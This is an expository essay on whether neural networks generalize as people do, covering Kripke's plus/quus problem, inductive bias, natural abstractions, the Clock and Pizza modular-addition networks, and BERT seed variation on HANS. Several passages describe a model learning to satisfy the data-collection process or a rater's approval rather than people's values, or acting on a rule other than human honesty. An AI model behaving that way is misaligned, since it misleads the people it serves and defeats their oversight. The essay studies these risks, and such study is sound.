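# Same Behaviour from Different Internal Algorithms, and Whether Machines Will Generalize as People Do

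## Why shared learning biases might make machines generalize as people do

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are trained rather than programmed line by line. Developers choose a network's architecture and run a training procedure that adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The training distribution is the range of inputs in those examples and how often each kind appears. In use, a network will also receive new inputs that are rare in that distribution or absent from it, and researchers call its behaviour on them out-of-distribution generalization.

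For many new inputs, people want the network to give the answer they would give themselves or would endorse if shown it. This is called matching generalization. The definition includes endorsement because people make mistakes, and someone who gets a twenty-digit sum wrong will still accept the correct total. One hope in alignment is that matching generalization takes fairly little effort to achieve, because people and networks share enough of the tendencies that lead a learner from examples to a general rule. The risk is that a network may reach the human answers in training by a procedure quite unlike the human one, and that the two procedures then give different answers on new inputs.

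### Finite examples fit many rules

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the underlying problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the book at the centre of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she may all along have meant a different function, "quus":

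x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. Both give 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Moving the threshold or replacing the 5 produces endless other rivals. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Philosophers define "grue" as green before some chosen date and blue after it, and every green thing anyone examined before that date fits both "grue" and "green".

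Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that she meant addition, and claims that she could not find one even with a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. An engineer can leave this question about meaning open. The practical question is which rule a learner will follow on larger numbers. For a trained network, that question has a definite answer, because the weights fix its output for 68 + 57 (or the probability of each output, if the network samples at random), and anybody can type in the sum and look.

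The extension of a rule or a trained model is the set of answers it gives over all inputs, including those that nobody ever tries. The extension of addition contains the triple (57, 68, 125), while the extension of quus contains (57, 68, 5) instead. Nobody can list the whole extension of a trained network, and the training examples reveal only a small part of it.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. The training distribution takes the place of the person's past sums. They argue that new test questions do not solve the problem, because a test set is also finite and only adds to the history that the rival rules have to fit. This problem is called underdetermination. The evidence fits several rules, so it cannot show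 which one the learner acquired.

### What makes a learner prefer one rule

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate this with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. A learner biased towards reasoning along the number line might guess "3,4 -> 5", while one biased towards strings that share characters with the original might guess "3,4 -> 3", and the example favours neither guess.

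One can treat a bias as a prior probability over functions, as *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) does in passing, and Bayes' rule then shows how much work the bias has to do. Write D for the sums a learner has seen. Then

P(plus | D) / P(quus | D) = [P(D | plus) / P(D | quus)] × [P(plus) / P(quus)]

Both rules predict every sum in D correctly, so the first ratio on the right equals 1 and only the second remains. A learner that starts out treating plus as a million times more probable than quus will still treat it as exactly a million times more probable after seeing all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. The data can eliminate other functions, but only the learner's bias favours one of these two over the other. For a network, the prior describes which functions training tends to reach, since networks do not carry out this calculation explicitly.

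Simplicity is the obvious candidate for such a bias. Kripke rejected it as a reply to the sceptic, but it would answer the practical question very well if networks do lean towards simple rules. Their ability to represent simple rules is not evidence that they favour them. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms can too, so this ability cannot explain why networks do well on data they have not seen. The same paper cites a more relevant proof, that wide networks have disproportionately large regions of parameter space in which they compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A training procedure that lands somewhere in parameter space is then more likely to land on one of these simpler functions.

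A general bias towards simplicity is not enough to make machines generalize as people do. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no inductive bias is useful for every problem, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports datasets on which networks generalized better by learning more complex functions. Matching human generalization depends on how close a network's bias is to the human one. A bias that works well on average but differs from people's will produce competent answers that people would not have given.

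### The argument from shared biases

The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. People who see the same examples extend them to new cases in much the same way, because they share inductive biases.
2. Networks that learn from human data come to share enough of these biases.
3. Therefore such networks will extend human examples to new cases as people would.

The first step has good support. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that babies already have biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes. But Kripke's own answer to his sceptic suggests another source of agreement. On that answer, an extension counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues observe that a speaker remains part of this practice, while a model at test time is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. If people agree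 partly because they keep correcting one another, a network could share every inborn human bias and still diverge from people after its training ends.

The second step is contested. A child hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words while learning a language, whereas developers train large language models on trillions, and Griffiths and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models lack human-like biases. But a single architecture can have very different biases depending on its initial weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) adopts a definition of biases that includes all the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds.

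Researchers can therefore train a bias into a network. In meta-learning, the network practises on a long series of small learning problems, each with a few examples to learn from and a few test items. Griffiths and colleagues explain that if the correct test answers always group objects by shape, the network comes to assume that new categories depend on shape. Reversing the test labels in their illustration gives the same network a bias towards colour instead. They suggest that training on very large bodies of text has a similar effect, so a pretrained model starts a new task with biases that an untrained one lacks. These biases can be more or less like human ones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over what language models can teach linguists, likens them to a collection of soft constraints from many sources, and explicitly declines to claim that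 current models share all the human ones.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith explains why it matters whether machines generalize as people do. Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes here in a personal capacity, expects advanced systems to face decisions that have no precedent in human practice. His main example is manipulation. People have a workable sense of which ways of influencing someone are manipulative, but they developed it among speakers of roughly equal powers. A system that can predict in detail how a listener will react to each possible phrasing will have to apply the concept far outside those conditions. It often can't ask for guidance, either because no human could follow the case or because its phrasing of the question would steer the reply. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, though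 people may still care a good deal about how it is done. In such cases, the standard for the machine's answer is what people would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of this kind of reasoning by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it. Step 3 therefore has a gap, because a model might accurately predict how people would extend "honest" to a new case and then act on some other rule.

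### Natural abstractions

A more ambitious version of the argument is that the agreement comes from the structure of the world. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, yet nothing in it would single the trees out. Trained image networks, by contrast, often have a simple internal marker for "tree", such as one neuron's activation or a direction in activation space, and such markers appear across a fair range of architectures and datasets.

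Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that remains relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk makes no difference to an observer across the field, because noise drowns out that information along the way. A system with limited capacity that has to predict distant events will do well to keep the summary and discard the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) states the general claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. One essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, criticizes the hypothesis. The hypothesis still needs inductive bias, since a molecular simulation predicts just as well without any abstractions. Limited capacity is what pushes people and networks towards the same summaries.

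Wentworth is less confident about human values than about trees. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. A second stage of training then has to make a system act on that representation, using data about what people want. Such data are always a proxy, so they fit both "do what people value" and "do what the data-collection process rewards". This is the plus-and-quus problem with higher stakes. Wentworth hopes the system will pick the first rule because it already contains a model of human values. For that to happen, the data must be good enough to point towards values but too noisy for the system to work out how the developers collected them, and he concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeds,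 and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term. These are one researcher's guesses from 2020, but they show that even a leading proponent of natural abstractions did not expect shared concepts to be enough.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this idea exact by working out when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Roughly, a concept must account for everything one part of the world reveals about another, and an observer must be able to work it out from either part alone. The bias of a bent coin is a simple example. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second thousand tosses from the first thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias closely. Wentworth and Lorell prove that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. However, the theorem assumes that the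 agents' predictions about the observable world already agree, and it is uncertain whether the predictions of people and machines will agree on new inputs.

### What matching behaviour leaves open

Nobody can observe an inductive bias directly. Wentworth's tree neurons are evidence from inside networks, and other researchers have compared the internal representations of networks and brains, but most of the evidence for step 2 is behavioural and comes from comparing people's answers with a network's on the same task. If the answers agree on every test input, the argument is that people and the network share a bias and will therefore agree on new inputs too. But agreement on the test is not enough to establish a shared bias, because a network can also match people by relying on a cue, a feature of the input that goes with the right answer in training but does not define it. For instance, a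 rater's approval usually accompanies a good outcome. In cases where it does not, a system that learned to produce approval will behave differently from one that learned to produce good outcomes, however closely the two systems agreed before.

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for this gap. His computational level describes which problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to reach its answers, and the implementation level describes how neurons or transistors carry out those steps. A system's internal algorithm, the sequence of computations that leads from input to output, belongs to the algorithmic level. Plus and quus differ at the computational level because they are different functions, while column addition and counting on a tally both compute plus and differ only at the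 algorithmic level. The threat to the shared-bias argument is that an algorithmic difference with no visible effect on the training distribution may lead to different outputs on new inputs, and so be a computational difference as well.

Griffiths and colleagues, who defend neural networks as models of the mind, give a strong reason to take seriously the possibility that different algorithms produce the same behaviour. Cognitive scientists long treated certain human abilities, such as combining familiar words into new sentences, as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. Neural networks now show much the same abilities. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour does not prove that people use a symbolic algorithm, since a different mechanism could approximate the symbolic rules extremely well without reproducing them perfectly. By the same reasoning, human-like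 behaviour in a network does not prove that the network uses a human algorithm, and an imperfect approximation may produce errors on inputs that no one has tested. They leave open how far alignment in behaviour requires alignment in mechanism.

An unfamiliar algorithm doesn't prove that a system will fail. Carlsmith imagines a system with a somewhat inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", that could still behave honestly in every case that matters. He makes a similar point in an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he says image classifiers may be reliable enough for their purpose even though doctored pictures that wouldn't deceive a person can fool them. Some language models appear to add with a bag of heuristics, which is a collection of many simple pattern detectors. Each detector gives a little support to some answers, and the combined support determines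 the output. Such a model and a person who adds in columns can both get 125 for 68 + 57, but this doesn't show whether they would also agree on a sum of forty digits.

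## When a different algorithm changes the answers on new inputs

People often confuse two questions about a pair of systems: whether they use the same internal algorithm, and whether they have the same extension, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Simple procedures provide examples of all four combinations of answers.

| | Same extension | Different extensions |
|---|---|---|
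| **Same algorithm** | Two computers with different chips run one sorting program | Two electronic adders follow the same steps, with room for 8 and 16 binary digits |
| **Different algorithms** | Insertion sort and merge sort put numbers in order | One person adds in columns, another recites a memorized table of sums |

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and joins the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The two algorithms go through different intermediate states but return the same list for any set of numbers, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which one had run.

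Two systems that share an algorithm can also disagree. Both adders in the table give 125 for 68 + 57. For 200 + 100, the larger one gives 300, but the smaller one cannot hold a number above 255, so it drops the top binary digit and gives 44. People have similar limits, since someone adding in her head may lose a carry she would have kept on paper. But this kind of difference between a person and a machine matters little for whether they generalize alike, because she would accept the machine's total as correct.

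A time limit can also make two algorithms that normally give the same answers produce different results. To sort a million numbers in random order, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. On a machine that stops after a billion comparisons, merge sort returns the sorted list, but insertion sort does not finish.

The memorized table is the worrying case for alignment. Someone who has memorized every sum of two numbers up to 99 gives the same answers as column addition for all of those sums, but can only guess at 100 + 100 or any other sum they haven't memorized.

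### How far agreement in training carries over

Using a different algorithm stops a model from generalizing as a person does only if it changes the model's answers on inputs that will come up. We can calculate a limit on how often that can happen. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model and the person each have one fixed answer to every input. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the training distribution and Q(x) its probability among the new inputs. Let D be the set of inputs on which they disagree, so that their rate of disagreement in training is e = P(D).

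Some inputs never occur in the training distribution, and u is their share of the new inputs. All others are covered. W is the largest factor by which any covered input becomes more common, which means that Q(x) ≤ W × P(x) for each of them. Adding this up over the covered part of D gives at most W × e. On the uncovered inputs, the worst possibility is that model and person disagree every time, which adds at most u. Therefore

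Q(D) ≤ W × e + u

Suppose a model and a person disagree on 0.1% of training inputs. Suppose also that 10% of the new inputs are ones training never covered, and that none of the others is more than 50 times as common as it was in training. The model and the person then disagree on at most 50 × 0.1% + 10% = 15% of the new inputs. In a million new inputs, up to 50,000 disagreements could be on inputs that were rare in training and have become more common, and up to 100,000 on inputs that training never covered.

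A model reaches this limit if every input in D becomes 50 times as common and the model gives a non-human answer to every uncovered input. Another model with an equally alien algorithm might agree with people on all the uncovered inputs. The limit would be the same for both, because the calculation uses no information about how either system works. Better accuracy in training reduces only one of the two terms. Cutting e tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the limit from 15% to 10.5%, and a perfect match in training would still leave it at 10%.

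Showing that e is small takes many human judgements. A tester who draws 3,000 inputs at random from the training distribution and finds no disagreement can be about 95% confident that e is no higher than 0.1%, because a model with that rate would show no disagreement in 3,000 draws only 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 human judgements.

A few inputs that are far more common than in training can also make the first term useless, since W is a maximum. If 1% of the new inputs were 2,000 times as common as in training, W × e would be 200%, which is too high to rule anything out. If those inputs are counted as uncovered instead, W goes back to 50, u rises to 11%, and the limit becomes 16%.

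An input counts as covered if the process that produced the training examples could have produced it, even if it never did. Few developers know that process well enough to say how probable a particular paragraph or forty-digit sum was, so in practice they group inputs into kinds and compare how common each kind is. This comparison works only if the mix within each kind stays the same. Otherwise, a rare member of a familiar kind, such as a sum with a long run of carries, may become far more common than the figures for the whole kind suggest.

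### How different starting odds lead to different answers

On inputs the training examples don't cover, a model's answers depend on which rule it has learned. When two rules predict the training examples equally well, as with plus and quus, those examples don't change a learner's odds between the two.

A person and a network might both learn to order words from lists such as "ant, bear, camel, donkey" and "cat, horse, monkey", which are in alphabetical order and also run from the shortest word to the longest. The person starts by treating alphabetical order as 1,024 times more probable than order by length, while the network starts by treating order by length as four times more probable. Training doesn't change these odds, because both rules fit every list. When the two have to arrange "bee", "elephant" and "lion", the person assigns a 99.9% probability to "elephant" going second, and the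 network assigns 80% to "lion". If each follows the rule to which it assigns the higher probability, they will agree on every training list but disagree on every list that the two rules order differently.

A shared preference for simple rules would not necessarily make the person and the network agree. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, a hypothesis's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. The person's odds correspond to an alphabetical rule 10 bits shorter than its rival, and the network's to one 2 bits longer. Both can be right about which rule is simpler, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, whatever the rule, but that amount can easily exceed the 12 bits that separate these two learners.

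Examples on which the rules differ change the odds much more than examples that fit both. Suppose that 1% of training lists are in the wrong order by mistake. A list that is alphabetical but not in order of length is then at least 99 times as probable under the alphabetical rule, so it multiplies the odds for that rule by at least 99. One such list moves the network's odds from 1:4 to about 25:1, and a second moves them past 2,400:1, which a million lists that fit both rules could not do.

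The network might instead learn to sort words by length and store the two awkward lists as exceptions. This rule also fits all the data, so again only inductive bias can disfavor it. Solomonoff's scheme penalizes it heavily. If each exception takes 20 bits to write down, each one divides the rule's prior probability by about a million. A network with plenty of spare capacity may penalize it much less.

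The argument also requires that, on each training example, both rules give the correct answer the same probability. Many networks output a probability for every possible answer, and training pushes them to raise the probability of the correct one. Two rules that always rank the same answer first can still give it different probabilities, and training can then favour one of them.

### Two ways to add on a clock

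Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. This task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can check a network's answer to every one.

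Many of these networks learned to place the 59 numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the spacing. In the Clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates, as in the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the result:

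Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza method avoids multiplying the two inputs. The network averages the two points, which gives a midpoint somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line is nearest, much as one might find which pair of opposite slices of a pizza a piece of pepperoni lies on. The midpoint's direction is half the angle that the network needs, and it may point the wrong way along the line. Taking absolute values solves both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and stays the same when t turns through half a circle. The result is

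Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It does not depend on c, so it scales all 59 scores equally, and the same answer still scores highest unless the factor is zero. It would be zero only if a and b were exactly opposite each other, which is impossible with an odd number of evenly spaced points. Clock and Pizza therefore give the same answer to every input in this task, provided the network computes both formulas exactly.

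The Clock and Pizza methods would not always agree on a twelve-hour clock. There, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. A single Pizza circle cannot distinguish the two pairs, but the Clock method can. Two algorithms can therefore agree on every input in one task and disagree in a closely related one. Even with 59 numbers, the Pizza scores for the most nearly opposite pairs shrink to about 2.7% of their full size, so a little noise could change the answer.

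Trained Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues removed circles from a Pizza network and a Clock network that both got every sum right when intact. With three circles left, the Pizza network got 91.4% of the sums right and the Clock network still got them all. With one circle, the Pizza network got only 32.8%. The algorithm also determined which sums failed, consistent with the formulas. With one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, whereas the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

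Because the networks gave identical answers, the researchers needed other evidence to identify each network's method. One of their measures, "distance irrelevance", is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, and close to 1 if it does not. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

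Which method a network learned depended on its design. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, lets a network multiply its inputs. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to full and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at higher strengths. The networks on both sides of the switch scored 100% on held-out sums. Networks also found other solutions. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and some of the others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The researchers left the algorithms of these other networks for later study.

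Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, it has no factors that would make this work exactly, but groups of neurons can use approximate ones. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons repeats its pattern 15 times around the 59 numbers, or about once every four numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups single one out. The paper found the same structure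 in a Clock network, so the two networks share an algorithm at this level of description.

### Whether algorithmic similarity is a matter of degree

There is no agreed level of description for deciding whether two machines use the same algorithm. LukasM raised the problem in *Algorithmic Similarity* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested, as an idea she had just thought of, comparing two machines that compute the same function by their entire histories of computation on every input. This would distinguish insertion sort from merge sort, but it would also distinguish two copies of one sorting program that store numbers in different formats, unless it included a rule for translating one history into the other.

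The graded view avoids the problem because it measures algorithmic similarity by how wide a range of inputs two systems agree on. A network that matches people only on ordinary photographs is a little like them, and one that also matches them on sketches, distorted pictures and invented shapes is more like them. The view is part of a dispute over neural networks as models of the brain. Its likely source is a 2023 publication by Pitkow. *When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) cites that publication, along with a 2022 paper by Schyns and colleagues, on how to determine algorithmic similarity. A 2023 letter by Schyns, Snoek and Daube, *Stimulus models test hypotheses in brains and DNNs*, appears to be a reply to Pitkow.

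The rival position sets three requirements, each stricter than the last: two systems must give the same responses, rely on the same features of the input, and process those features by the same algorithm. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* concentrates on features, examining whether people and networks use the same information in a face to identify it. Real-world images contain many features that occur together, and researchers generally do not know which of them a network uses, so they cannot predict its answers to images in which those features occur separately. But the paper also calls for extensive tests of how people and networks generalize, because such tests can reveal otherwise hidden details of an algorithm. A supporter of the graded view could accept all of this, since a network that relies on the wrong feature will agree with people over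 a narrower range of inputs.

The graded view has a practical advantage, because people can measure agreement without first deciding what counts as the same algorithm. It also fits the disagreement bound. When a new kind of input is added to training and the model's answers on it are checked against human answers, that kind of input moves out of the uncovered share u, where disagreement could be total, and into the share where disagreement has been measured.

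However, the view fails as an account of what an algorithm is. Insertion sort and merge sort give the same output for every list, so the view implies that they are as similar as two algorithms can be. A defender might count running time, or errors after damage, as part of a system's behaviour. That would distinguish the two sorts, and Clock from Pizza, but similarity would no longer depend only on the range of inputs. It is also unclear what counts as a wide range, and width matters less than whether the range includes the inputs that will come up. If quus departs from addition only above a trillion, the two agree on more sums than anyone will ever check but still disagree on infinitely many.

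Much of the dispute comes from a difference in purpose. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes researchers who hold that if "qualitatively different systems" produce the similarities between people and networks, then the claim that networks are good models of brains "is simply wrong". That is reasonable for scientists trying to explain the brain. But a developer who wants a network to generalize as people do can accept a different mechanism if it gives the right answers. A Pizza network, for example, adds as well as a Clock network despite being a poor model of it.

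The developer can still use the mechanism as evidence of how the model will behave on inputs where nobody has compared it with people, and where the graded view therefore has no data. If researchers could establish that a model adds column by column, passes each carry to the next column and has enough memory for forty digits, they would have good reason to expect it to get forty-digit sums right. Agreement with people on shorter sums would be much weaker evidence, because a model using a memorized table would give the same answers.

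## Networks trained on data that fit two rules

Researchers can recreate the problem of plus and quus in experiments. They train a network on examples that two rules fit equally well, or almost equally well, and test it on inputs for which the rules give different answers. If they repeat the training many times and change only random details, they also learn whether the data and the network's design determine which rule it learns or whether that depends on chance.

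### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer, which turns BERT's output into an answer. Each copy learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs with human labels.

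The copies behaved similarly on new MNLI pairs. Each scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

Part of that score could come from a word-overlap cue. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", and a system that only checks for shared words will get this pair right. It will also wrongly label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that support the cue and 261 that contradict it.

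The data therefore fit the cue only approximately, and 261 counterexamples would have been enough for the Bayesian learner of the previous section to reject it. But a network that got all 261 wrong and everything else right would still score 99.93% on the training set. Of the 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get those right by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern, and use the overlap cue for everything else.

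To distinguish networks that use the cue from networks that understand grammar, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The cue gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs, which makes such pairs about 750 times as common as in the MNLI training data. This ratio is W in the disagreement limit, and it is large enough to raise an error rate of 0.07% in training to 50% on HANS.

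The 100 copies of BERT were nearly always right when the cue led to the correct answer. But when it led to the wrong one, accuracy varied widely from copy to copy on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. Random guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
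| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Each row is based on 1,000 pairs, so the standard error from sampling is at most 1.6 percentage points. The MNLI test could not distinguish a copy that got every pair with a swapped subject and object wrong from one that got two-thirds of them right. By contrast, all the copies failed on the passive sentences in the last row. They also did badly when the second sentence was a series of consecutive words from the first, as in "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors", and no copy scored above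 14% on that group as a whole.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but for different reasons than the networks do. On a sample of HANS pairs, online workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap cue is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the variation to the many settings of the weights that have almost equally low error on MNLI. Small chance differences in training then determine which of these settings a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation. The copies that did relatively well on the rearranged sentences and the copies that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low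 error with higher error between them.

When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. The improvement did not always extend to kinds of sentence that they left out of the added data. In one test, the added data included many pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from a passive first sentence, but none in which it did. BERT then got every passive pair of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned from the added data to treat a passive sentence as a sign that nothing follows.

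### When the random seed decides

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same instability in systems closer to practical use. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To find out whether such models also behave alike on other inputs, they changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. They then compared these models on stress tests, sets of inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

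Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model relies on a cue because it is informative in training. For example, one network that diagnosed skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The ink recorded the doctors' judgement, so any model that makes the best use of those data will rely on it, whatever its random seed. In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the cue could score just as well, but nothing in the training process reliably selects that model.

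D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

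The difference can stay hidden until the equipment changes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and examined two of them closely. The probabilities of disease that these two gave were about equally reliable for all four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in the training data.

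McCoy, Min and Linzen had kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and guessed that copies might vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by pretraining a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their HANS scores varied widely, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed made a difference. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have improved the HANS score very little, if at all.

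The seed can determine socially important behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues tested models that rate how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other occupations. They then correlated each model's gender associations with the proportion of women in each job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across 100 models of similar accuracy.

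Some variation between seeds comes only from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task. The standard deviation of the smaller model's test error was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this problem on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Their ResNet-50 copies differed more on ObjectNet than randomly scattered errors would explain (p = 0.002), but not on the ordinary ImageNet test (p = 0.2).

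### How children and networks form questions

Children face a similar ambiguity when they learn to ask yes/no questions in English. "The boy can read" becomes "Can the boy read?", and two rules would produce this change. One moves the first auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "has", to the front of the sentence. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The boy who has talked can read". Moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Can the boy who has talked read?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the boy who talked can read?"

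Children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is correct. Even so, *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which children reliably chose the main-clause rule, with occasional first-auxiliary errors. Some linguists infer that people have an inborn bias towards hierarchical structure, in which clauses nest inside one another. Others think the rest of the language contains enough evidence of nesting for a learner without that bias.

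Yedetore and colleagues tested the second view by training networks on 9.6 million words that adults had spoken to American and Canadian children, close to the low end of what a child hears. They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time, to predict the next word. The networks learned the general patterns of the speech well. The researchers then gave them six versions of each question and recorded which version each network assigned the highest probability. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The type most often ranked highest was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. Two of the six versions put the main-clause auxiliary at the front and leave the clause inside the subject intact. One of these two ranked highest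 26% of the time for the LSTMs and 27% for the transformers, below the 33% expected from picking at random.

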